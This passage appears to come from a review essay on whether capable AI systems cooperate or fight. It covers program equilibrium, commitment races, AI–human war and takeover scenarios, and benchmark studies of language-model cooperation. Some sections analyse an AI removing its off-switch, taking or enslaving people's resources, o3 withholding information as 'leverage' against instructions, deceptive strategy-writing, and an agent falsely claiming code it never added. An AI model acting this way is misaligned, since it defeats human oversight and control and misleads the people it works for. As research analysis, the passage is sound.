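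In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) suggest checking an agent's actions instead of the agent. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange three nights in hotels and a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels rated 7 out of 10 or better, and send the passport only to the consulate. It works inside software called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee. The Airlock blocks each action unless the agent first supplies a valid proof that the action respects the terms. When the agent proves that it has finished the job, the Airlock releases the fee without asking the family.

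The family doesn't need to know whether the agency's agent is honest, because if it tries to book a partner hotel with a rating of 5, it can't produce a valid proof and the booking fails. The parties do have to confirm that the Airlock is running the agreed software. They do this through remote attestation, in which the computer's hardware certifies what is running on it. They must also trust the proof checker and the descriptions of what each tool does.

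This is a more promising answer than reading an opponent's mind, but it works only where an agent has no other way to act. An agency's travel agent can act only through the tools in the Airlock. A state has soldiers, factories and other computers, so even a perfectly verified program may not determine whether the state attacks. Program equilibrium seems much more likely to help software agents trade than to help armed rivals disarm. Most of the rivals' work would be giving the program real control over their weapons.

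### Language models that read and write strategies

Recent experiments set the verification problem aside, since the organisers run exactly what the players submit. These experiments instead test whether language models can understand a strategy, respond with a good one, and reach cooperation.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative strategy names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. More recent models would probably score higher, but none of these programs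 was designed to fool its reader.

The researchers then had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages, and between stages the model could study its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some players to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when useful. The deceptive players wrote misleading code and tried more often to exploit their opponents, but they didn't score much better than those opponents.

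Which types succeeded depended on the game. In a simulation where high-scoring types spread, both the honest and the deceptive types could take over in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid and could harm each other by taking the wrong colour, the players told only to maximise their score took over.

These results are weak evidence for program equilibrium itself. The players met repeatedly, so ordinary reciprocity could explain the cooperation, and the models had probably seen tit-for-tat many times in training. After the first stage, their programs also relied less on reading the opponent's code and more on how the opponent had behaved. Transparency alone is evidently not enough to produce cooperation. In an earlier study that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention, AI agents that learned by trial and error could see each other's workings but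 failed to settle on cooperation.

Lin and colleagues had o4-mini write a program in response to its partner's program, then swap roles and repeat. In three small games, the programs quickly reached the best outcome. One game gave both players 11 if they coordinated well and −30 if they narrowly missed. Performance was unstable in a harder task, where two agents had to collect food together. The players always shared the same goal, so the experiments show that models can use code to coordinate, but not that they would cooperate when they could gain by cheating.

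Glass's experiment is closer to the one-shot dilemma, and its strategies are short documents in plain English rather than code. One player receives 60 units and either shares them equally or takes everything. A language model makes that choice after reading both players' documents. Each of the nine strategies played every opponent in both roles. "Mirror", which shares only with strategies that would share with it, scored highest. The strategy that always took everything came last, and the one that always shared came second to last.

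When two Mirror strategies meet, sharing and taking are both consistent with their rules, as they seemed to be for two FairBots. Löb's theorem proves that two FairBots cooperate, but no such theorem applies to strategies written in English. The language model acting as judge chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the judge rather than the strategies. Two other models gave the same decision as the first in 79 and 78 of the 81 pairings, so the results don't depend much on which of the three is the judge. However, both sides must accept the judge's reading, and a more suspicious judge could read the same two strategies and have both players take everything.

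## When does greater capability fail to prevent conflict, or make it worse?

AI systems that could check each other's programs or build a joint successor would have ways of settling disputes that people lack. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni accept this, but they argue that such systems might still fight wars that leave all of them worse off, even if none of them is stupid. A system may be able to do great harm before it can make a binding promise, or becoming trustworthy may require it to give up too much.

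### Dangerous before trustworthy

Nobody knows whether AI systems will be able to plan cyberattacks before they can prove to a suspicious rival that they have given up control of their weapons. Proving this requires hardware that both sides trust and a rival able to check the proof. If the ability to attack comes first, there will be a period when AI systems can fight a destructive war but can't make the credible promises that would avert it. That period might be short, but a war during it could decide who controls the more capable systems that come later.

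A system that could make itself transparent might still choose not to. Suppose A is six months ahead of its rival B, and B could read A only if A rebuilt itself in a simpler design. Rebuilding would use up A's lead, which is worth 30 to A, but would remove a 50% risk of a war in which A would lose 40. A would give up 30 to avoid an expected loss of 20, so it stays opaque. B could offer to compensate A for the delay, but A would need some way to trust that offer.

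Some facts are hard to check even with full access. Conditional disclosure works for a secret weapon because A can show the design and B's program can test it. But A's advantage might instead be its skill at improvising under attack, which no single document or line of code contains. B could run copies of A through simulated wars, but it would have to know which wars to simulate and whether the copies were trying their hardest.

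War would remain possible for these reasons, but we can infer little from them about how likely it would be. The first two also depend partly on developers, who could work on verification before anyone needs it and make systems readable from the start, when no one would yet lose a lead by doing so.

### Demands that don't fit together

Agents that can bind themselves perfectly can also bind themselves to incompatible demands. Suppose A and B must each commit in advance to demanding a share of 100. If the demands total 100 or less, each gets what it demanded. If they total more, the two fight and get nothing. Each thinks there is a 75% chance the other will demand 30 and a 25% chance it will demand 50.

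Demanding 50 is safe because it is compatible with either demand the other side might make. Demanding 70 succeeds only if the other side demands 30, so its expected value is 0.75 × 70 = 52.5. Because this is more than 50, both sides demand 70 and get nothing.

Each reasoned correctly from false beliefs, since neither was going to ask for 30. Agents with accurate beliefs can also end up fighting, so better prediction could prevent this mistake without ruling out conflict. Suppose each demands 30 with probability 3/7 and 70 with probability 4/7, and both know this. Demanding 70 yields an average of 3/7 × 70 = 30, the same as demanding 30, while demanding 50 yields only about 21. Neither can do better by changing its strategy, so this is an equilibrium. They fight about a third of the time, and each gets 30 on average instead of the 50 from an equal split.

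The equal split is also an equilibrium, and two agents who both expect it will reach it. It is the obvious choice when they are dividing a pile of money, but much less obvious when one side is stronger, needs the prize more, or made most of it.

Inspecting the other side's commitment helps only if it is done in time. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. If verification is slow, both may lock in the demand before either learns what the other has done.

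### Races to commit

If B has irrevocably demanded 70 and A knows it, A can have 30 or nothing, so A gives way. Each side therefore wants to commit first. Game theorists call this situation Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, but if both drivers do this at the same time, they crash.

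The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that agents who care only about the future consequences of their actions are prone to commitment races. He describes these agents as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves, however those threats came about.

The outcome of these races depends on which agent knows about the other's commitment, not on which commits first. If A can predict that B will be stubborn, A gives way before B has committed. An agent that can't foresee B's stubbornness can't react to it, so skill at prediction, which helps in the stag hunt, can be a handicap here. This also gives each agent a reason to commit early, before it has learned enough about the other to be influenced and before it has thought carefully about what to commit to.

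In Kokotajlo's example of a hasty commitment, two AI systems each decide to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. They meet years later and end up in an all-out war.

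Two such standards can differ only slightly. In the earlier trade, A values X at 80 and Y at 20, while B values X at 30 and Y at 70. Suppose each gets nothing without a deal. The Nash solution gives X to A and Y to B, for gains of 80 and 70. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves one eleventh of X to B, so that each gains about 72.7. If A has committed to the first standard and B to the second, they disagree about only one eleventh of X, but each loses at least 70 if neither gives way.

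One objection is that people can make threats too, but rarely get into such fights. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could adopt a lifelong vow of revenge by changing its code, whereas a person usually needs a terrible provocation. Some AI systems might also be harder to retaliate against, or have less reason to protect a reputation. And people do make brutal threats and get into ruinous fights, especially where there is no government. He doesn't claim that disaster is the likely outcome, and he described his claims as weakly held.

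*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted in April 2025, took the opposite view of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. It first proposed that an agent could escape the other side's influence by making its own commitment final before simulating the other side. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and narrowed the claim to say that the method can stop a slight overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

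Under a rule that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has promoted, an agent refuses unfair demands some of the time instead of always. Suppose B thinks A's fair share is 50, but A demands 55. If B accepts with a probability just under 50/55, or about 91%, A expects slightly less than 50 and so gains nothing by demanding more than B thinks is fair. They fight about 9% of the time, whereas they would fight every time if B rejected every unfair demand. If A demands 70, B accepts only about 71% of the time. The rule therefore works better when the agents' ideas of fairness are closer.

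### Making a clash less destructive

Another approach, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer suggested in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), is to keep the demands the same but change what happens when they clash.

Suppose A and B each send a delegate to bargain, and neither can tell how hard the delegates will push. If the delegates' demands clash, a war leaves each side with −40. A and B then agree to have the delegates bargain exactly as before, but settle any clash with a less destructive contest that leaves each side with −10. The outcome is the same as before if a delegate gives way, and both sides are 30 better off if neither does. The change is "safe" because A and B don't have to estimate how likely a clash is, or agree on who should get what.

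Replacing war with a milder contest works only if the delegates don't become more aggressive. A delegate that knows it will lose 10 instead of 40 in a clash has less reason to give way, and more frequent clashes could cancel the benefit. The delegates must therefore treat the milder contest as if it were the war. It would be strange to ask this of a human ambassador, but a developer might be able to build an AI system that does it.

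The idea grew out of a proposal for dealing with blackmail. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld came up with the proposal in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year. An agent with a surrogate goal adds something harmless to the things it wants to prevent, such as the making of a platinum sphere of a particular size. It dislikes the sphere exactly as much as the real harm a blackmailer could do, so a blackmailer can threaten to make the sphere and expect the same ransom. If the agent refuses to pay and the blackmailer carries out the threat, the blackmailer makes a harmless sphere instead of doing the real harm.

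This works only if the blackmailer cooperates by threatening to make spheres instead of doing the real harm. It may do so if making spheres takes fewer resources, but not if it enjoys the harm. It must also believe that the target really dislikes spheres, and an agent has an obvious motive to fake a dislike of harmless things.

A safe Pareto improvement has a similar weakness, because it relies on a prediction about how the delegates would play two different games. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) works out what follows from assumptions about which outcome of one game corresponds to which outcome of another. If those assumptions are wrong, switching games could leave a player worse off.

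The method was originally meant for parties who can't put probabilities on what their delegates will do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies parties who do have such beliefs and try to get the best result on average. Each party submits a program that can read the other's. If their first choices lead to a wasteful outcome, the programs can renegotiate to one that is better for both parties. Under mild assumptions about their beliefs, both parties prefer programs that renegotiate.

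But renegotiation guarantees each party only the least it could get in any outcome that wastes nothing. In the example with the delegates, that is 0, because one such outcome gives all 100 to the other side. Each party can therefore count on avoiding the −40 of a war, but not on getting any of the prize. Avoiding war would still be a large gain for agents that could devastate each other.

### Threats that become believable

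Being better able to make binding commitments can also lead to more threats. Suppose A can destroy something that B values at 40, would lose 10 by doing so, and demands 30 to leave it alone. If A can't commit to carrying out the threat, B can safely refuse, because A would only lose 10 by following through. A foresees this and doesn't make the threat. If A can commit, B is better off giving up 30 than losing 40, so A has a reason to make the threat.

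Now suppose A learns to bind itself visibly to its threats. An ordinary victim pays, since paying loses 30 and refusing loses 40. Some victims may have bound themselves never to pay, but if they can't prove it, A can't tell them from the others. If half of all victims have done this, A gains 30 from each victim who pays and loses 10 on each who doesn't, an average gain of 10. A therefore threatens everyone and carries out half its threats. Victims lose 35 on average, where before they lost nothing.

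A keeps making threats until more than three quarters of its victims refuse to pay. If victims could prove in advance that they would never pay, A would leave them alone, because it would know it could only lose 10 by threatening them. Credibility that only helps A make threats does harm, which victims could undo if they could also make their refusals credible.

This makes partial progress risky. Aggressors might learn to commit before victims do, or victims might be able to commit but not to prove that they have. A policy of refusing threats also has to define what counts as a threat. A supplier who won't deliver until a customer pays is making a reasonable request, but other cases are harder to classify, and two agents that classify them differently face the same problem as in Kokotajlo's example.

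### Learning to want the other side to lose

So far A and B have wanted only to do well for themselves. Clifton and colleagues warn that some AI systems might be spiteful, meaning that they would give something up to make another party worse off. Training can produce spite if it rewards relative success. Suppose two systems have the same number of points, and the developer keeps the one that finishes with more. A system that gives up 1 point to destroy 3 of its rival's goes 2 points ahead, and the developer keeps it. If the developer instead kept every system that reached a fixed score, the same move would only lower the system's own score.

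Spite, where each side subtracts part of the other's payoff from its own, narrows the range of settlements both would accept. In the earlier dispute over a prize of 100, where A had a 60% chance of winning a war, the range changes as follows.

| How much of the other's payoff each side subtracts | Splits that both prefer to war (A's share) | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 to 75 | 25 |
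| Half | 58.3 to 66.7 | 8.3 |
| All | None: a share of 62.5 only equals war | 0 |

In the last row, each side cares only about how much more it has than the other. War destroys resources on both sides, but neither minds a loss that the other shares. If each cares more about the other's losses than about its own gains, both can prefer war to any settlement. Moderate spite also makes war more likely. When the range of splits that both sides prefer to war is only 8.3 wide, a small disagreement about who would win is enough to rule out every split.

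Greater capability doesn't widen the range of settlements both sides would accept, because the problem is what the parties want. However, it is uncertain how often training would produce such preferences. A program that learns Go by playing against itself learns only from winning and losing, but it never meets a situation in which both sides could gain. Experiments would be needed to show whether a more general system would carry the habit of beating its opponent into a negotiation. The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying how spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge in language models and how far such traits spread to new situations.

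### A rival that keeps getting stronger

Rapid growth in one side's capability can itself be a reason for war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining theory of war to a conflict between people and AI systems that have their own goals and roughly human levels of power. He thinks the usual obstacles to a settlement would be especially large.

People would expect AI systems to become much stronger, so people would face the same commitment problem as the declining side in the two-period example. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow steadily as developers use more data and computing power, but also to jump unexpectedly, and perhaps to accelerate once AI systems improve themselves. Sudden jumps worry him most, because Fearon argued in a later paper that parties can often keep reaching settlements as power shifts gradually.

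The most natural concessions would also change the balance of power. If an AI system agrees to an off-switch, it becomes weaker and can expect people to demand more. If people let a system improve itself a little, it becomes a little stronger. The Finns faced the same difficulty when Stalin demanded islands from them.

Humans and AIs could easily disagree about who would win a war between them. Nobody knows how to turn a score on an AI capability test into a chance of victory, and there has never been such a war to learn from. Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident. Someone who thinks of AI systems as tools may put humanity's chance of winning at 100% and see no reason to negotiate.

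A war that did break out might be hard to limit. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt. If both sides fight a limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side limits its fighting, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should limit its fighting only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

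Human enemies have often limited their wars by using what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, conspicuous lines that each side expects the other to respect. Armies have stopped at rivers and refrained from using gas. These limits work best when they apply to both sides, because each side can then answer a violation in kind. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory that humans could spare in return for AI systems sparing theirs.

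To address these causes, Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and clearly separating military from civilian AI systems. He even considers giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that a conflict could be about a border.

The argument about focal points may be too pessimistic. An AI system that has learned from human writing knows what a border or a hospital means to people, and data centres could play the role for it that cities play for people. The argument about growth is more convincing, because it holds even if both sides understand each other perfectly. But it depends on the assumption that AI systems would act together against people. Goldstein defends this assumption by describing how they might pool money, form police forces or start a rebellion in a weak state.

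### When one side can win cheaply

All of this concerns parties strong enough to hurt each other. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or retaliate. He thought "the laws of humanity" would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not, and the creatures could have no property or rights against their masters. Hume believed that justice exists because it is useful to everyone who takes part, and the strong would gain nothing from being just to the helpless.

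Hume thought people already stood in this relation to animals. He added that Europeans' great superiority over the native peoples of America had tempted Europeans to imagine that they stood in the same relation to those peoples, and to throw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. His example shows that the gentleness of the strong may protect the weak very little when nothing else restrains the strong.

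The bargaining model leads to a similar result. Suppose A has a 99% chance of winning a prize of 100, and a war would cost each side 1. A expects 98 from war and B expects nothing. They can still settle, but A will insist on at least 98, so B gets 2 at most. If settling would require A to spend 3 on monitoring B, even a settlement that gave A the whole prize would leave it with only 97, so A would prefer war. Goldstein accepts that his analysis stops applying at this point, since people don't bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill.

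American history provides some evidence on a smaller scale. *Raid or Trade?* (1994), by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, argues that white settlers mostly negotiated for Native American land while fighting was expensive for them, and took it by force more often later. It attributes part of this change to the growth of a standing army, which shifted the costs of fighting from settlers to taxpayers. The number of settlers and their demand for land also changed over the same period, as did many other things, so the army's effect is hard to isolate. But the pattern fits the theory, and explaining it doesn't require assuming that the settlers became less intelligent or worse at negotiating.

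### Legal rights as a reason to keep the peace

If a strong party restrains itself only when it has something to lose, giving it something to lose may help. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein propose this for AI systems in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). The paper starts with a game in which humans and AI systems can each attack or ignore the other side. Attacking means trying to destroy the other side or permanently disempower it.

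"AI Rights for Human Safety" argues that present law puts people and AI systems with different goals in a prisoner's dilemma. AI companies own their systems. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals would prefer one that shares 80%, so it will shut the system down or reprogram it. If the system resists, police and even soldiers will take the company's side. A system that understands this expects people in general to attack it and has a reason to strike first, which gives people a reason to strike before it does.

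Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish AI systems for bad behaviour would change little, since a system that expects to be shut down has hardly anything left to fear. They also argue that a right against arbitrary shutdown would not be enough, because people could withdraw it whenever it became inconvenient, and every benefit it gave AI systems would be a loss for people.

One proposal is to give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to sue. But courts could enforce billions of small bargains. People might, for example, give an AI computing power in return for a cancer treatment. Each side would then lose all future trade with the other if it destroyed the other.

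Suppose a prisoner's dilemma has the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and trade adds 7 to each side's payoff when neither attacks. Peace is then worth 10 to each side, and attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 5, so peace becomes an equilibrium. Mutual attack remains one too, because a side that holds back alone gets 0 instead of 1. The game is now a stag hunt, and a side should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in six chance that the other will. If trade added only 2.5, it would need to be at least two thirds sure. The gains from trade must therefore be large, and each side must see that the other values them.

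Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AI systems of moderate power. Weaker systems can't threaten anyone, and overwhelmingly strong ones may need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from attacking them. Salib and Goldstein think the middle range is wide, because people could keep a comparative advantage in some work long after AI systems become better at everything.

Like Hall's, that argument leaves out the option of defeating people and taking what they own. The 5 for a successful attack would have to include the land, power stations and computers that the winner captures, and all the work it could do with them. If these are worth more than 10, the rights don't prevent an attack.

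Property also makes its owner stronger. An AI system that earns money can buy more computing power, and people who see this happen may come to fear the shift in power that Goldstein describes in his other paper. But there is a good answer to the objection that people would break their word under this proposal. Because they would profit from each exchange, they would have a continuing reason to let the courts enforce the contracts, which they would not have with a right against shutdown.

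### Would a patient ruler leave people something?

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) considers an AI system that is indifferent to people's welfare and too strong for them to punish. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. Thompson argues that even this system would probably not take everything, for the same reason that a sensible king doesn't tax his peasants until they starve.

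Suppose the system could seize 100 units of zinc this year. People would then have little reason or ability to produce more, and it could take only 10 units in each later year. It could instead tax them 40 units every year, leaving them enough to keep working. If it values each year δ times as much as the year before, taxing is worth 40 / (1 − δ) and seizing everything is worth 100 + 10δ / (1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when δ is two thirds or more. Thompson expects such a system to be very patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

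In Thompson's model, people do better if they can move between several such systems, because each system then has to limit what it takes in order to keep its subjects. He notes that this protection disappears if the systems collude. Systems that were better at cooperating would presumably find it easier to collude.

Thompson's bleakest case is a system that gets only one chance to take anything. People could respond by producing just enough to live on, so that there was nothing worth stealing. To get more zinc, the system would then have to pay in advance. Thompson takes the idea from research on how villagers traded with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. But in this version of the model the system can only trade, steal or leave people alone, and can't force them to work. Elsewhere in the paper, Thompson says that enslavement fits his theory, with the system as a rational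 slave-owner who keeps people fed and healthy for the sake of their output. So a system that doesn't take everything may still leave people with very bad lives.

The most important assumption is that the system can't replace the people it robs. In the example, its income falls to 10 a year after it has seized everything. If it could instead get 50 a year by building machines on the same land, seizing everything would bring 100 in the first year and 50 in each later year, while taxing would bring 40 every year. Seizing would then be better however patient the system was. Thompson relies on comparative advantage here too, arguing that the system would have better uses for its computing power than mining zinc. This might be true while computing power is scarce, but a system that could cheaply build simple machines to mine the zinc would not have to use its best hardware.

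Patience can even make an attack more attractive. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) concludes that without strong alignment or institutional safeguards, a sufficiently capable system with a long enough time horizon will choose confrontation. This result seems to contradict Thompson's because it depends on the possibility that people will use an off-switch they control, whereas Thompson's depends on people producing zinc.

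Suppose a system gains 1 a year for as long as it runs, and each year there is a 1% chance that people will switch it off. If its discount factor δ is 0.5, its future is worth 1.98 with the off-switch and 2 without it, so it would gain little by removing the switch. If δ is 0.99, its future is worth about 50 with the switch and 100 without it. This more patient system would accept almost an even chance of destruction to get rid of the switch, unless people were producing something for it that it couldn't get any other way.

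## Do more capable AI systems cooperate more?

The people in the Warwick and Heidelberg experiments differed only modestly in ability. Language models differ much more, and researchers can give dozens of them the same game with the same instructions. Some stronger models cooperate more than weaker ones, but others cooperate much less. Knowing who developed a model is often more useful for predicting its behavior than knowing how capable it is.

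### When helping costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried to remove every reason not to cooperate. Ten copies of a model worked together for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information distributed among them. Each agent always had two tasks, needed four particular pieces for each, and earned $10,000 in simulated money for each task it completed. A public directory listed who held which pieces. Agents could send as many requests and answers as they liked, and they kept any piece they shared. Every agent was instructed to cooperate with the others to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

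The best plan is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A task takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 200 tasks (10 × 2 × 10). A simple program that followed this plan finished 204 on average. The table gives each model's output as a percentage of that ceiling, first in the ordinary game and then in two versions where the system took over part of the work.

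| Model | Ordinary game | System makes all requests | System answers all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 is more capable than the smaller o3-mini but completed only a third as many tasks. Across the eight models, the correlation between output and general ability was 0.16 (p = 0.71). If the two were unrelated, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong 71% of the time.

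Eight models are too few to show that ability and cooperation are unrelated. The data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and a study of this size would need to find a correlation of about 0.7 for it to be statistically significant. Yadav and colleagues also measured ability by scores on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and these scores don't quite measure skill at planning or predicting others. Still, o3 alone is enough to show that high ability doesn't guarantee cooperation.

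### Unwilling or unable?

A model may do badly because it won't share or because it doesn't ask for what it needs. The last two columns of the table separate these problems. o3 reached 95% of the ceiling when the system answered every request, so it could plan and submit its work. It reached 15% when the system made the requests and o3 had to answer them and submit its tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It shared readily but was bad at getting what it needed.

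The notes that o3 wrote before acting support this reading. In about 39% of them, o3 explicitly discussed withholding information or using it as leverage, which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did in their notes. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although it could share the information for free and had been instructed to maximise the whole group's earnings. When Yadav and colleagues paid agents $1,000 for each piece they shared, o3's output nearly tripled, to about 49% of the ceiling, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's hardly changed.

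In Dafoe's terms, o3 had much of the skill needed to cooperate but not the disposition. The evidence about o3-mini is less clear. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, so unwillingness to share doesn't easily explain why its output fell from 50% to 17% of the ceiling when the system made requests on its behalf. The larger number of requests may have confused it.

Output also rose when the researchers spelled out the best plan in the instructions, doubling for GPT-5-mini and increasing by 83% for o3. The plan told agents both to ask for information and to send it, so it may have corrected either problem.

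### Do reasoning models free-ride?

Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to reason at length before answering. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared early versions of these reasoning models with conventional ones in a public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven shared one pot, an agent got back only about 0.23 (1.6/7) of each token it contributed, so it did best in any single round by contributing nothing.

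Before contributing, each agent also chose between two groups, each with its own pot. In one group, members received another 20 tokens, which they could spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent gave the recipient one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment. If everyone joined this group and contributed everything, each could end the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

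| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The first four are conventional models, and each contributed more than any reasoning model. People in a similar experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average. But the paper's title doesn't fully describe the results for o3-mini, whose average contribution rose as it reasoned more. The researchers ran o1-preview and the high-effort version of o3-mini only once each, and all the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the study can't show how reasoning affects models in general.

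Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately didn't tell the agents what to aim for. In its explanations, o1-mini assumed that it should maximise its own payoff and concluded that it should contribute nothing. A human player might make the same assumption about a game with scores, so the result is weaker evidence of selfishness than the behaviour of o3, which withheld information after being told to help the group.

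The models also enforced cooperation differently from people. People punished about 1.7 times for every reward they gave, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. Rewards move tokens from one agent to another, so they help the group only if they lead someone to contribute more.

### When agents remember too much

An agent that reciprocates must remember what its partner did, so a longer memory ought to help it cooperate. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models that anyone can download. Two or three copies of a model played one of four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. The researchers told the agents that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another and instructed them to aim for long-term rewards. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

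A little memory greatly increased cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, Google's Gemma 3 12B cooperated 3% of the time with no memory and always cooperated when it could see one past round. But in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew longer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma with two rounds of memory, but only 21% of the time with 80.

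The content of the history mattered more than its length. In another game, the researchers kept 80 rounds visible but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, and cooperation largely recovered. When agents have a long memory, a single defection stays visible for dozens of rounds, and they may keep responding to it. They would then have trouble recovering from an accidental defection, as two players using grim trigger do.

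Reasoning often worsened the drop in cooperation that came with longer memory. In the game where its cooperation dropped most, Llama 3.3 70B with 80 rounds of memory always cooperated if it gave only its decision, but cooperated just 7% of the time if it first wrote out its reasoning. Liu and colleagues picked this out as an extreme case. Larger size didn't reliably prevent the drop. The larger GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma if it had any memory, but in a public goods game its cooperation fell from 75% to 4% as its memory grew from two rounds to 80.

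### Two programmers, one program

Agents that want the same thing can still cooperate badly. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. In each task, the two agents had to add different features to the same software. They worked on separate copies, could message each other, and succeeded only if their combined code passed the tests for both features.

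Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents that divided the work of coding two features succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both. Messaging each other led to fewer conflicting edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate. The pairs would agree on who should edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do.

The researchers examined 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, an agent clearly explained what it was doing and its partner carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner couldn't check. For example, one agent promised to add a few lines and later said it had, but the lines were missing from the finished program. Poor communication, such as ignoring a direct question, accounted for the other 26%. The broken and uncheckable promises are a small version of the commitment problem, although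 neither agent had anything to gain by cheating.

Larger teams did worse. On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four. Some decline is expected because a larger team has more parts that must all work. If each agent's part worked independently with the same probability, success would have fallen to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The rest of the decline suggests that coordination became harder.

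Khatua and colleagues compare pairs of agents with a single agent that can see all the code at once, which is a demanding standard. They don't include pairs of human programmers for comparison. The stronger models' performance also dropped more in pairs partly because they did better alone, which left more room for a drop. The weakest model did badly both alone and in pairs.

### Similar competitors, different partners

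The widest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including auctions, bargaining games and several versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The models played similarly in games of competition and coordination; for instance, all scored between 0.28 and 0.38 on an index of competitiveness. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

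The main prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and lasted ten rounds, which the players knew. Affonso found three patterns of play:

- GPT-5 Nano almost always defected, from the first round to the last.
- Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9, then always defected in round 10.
- Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated at first, and still did so 57% of the time in round 10. People typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round.

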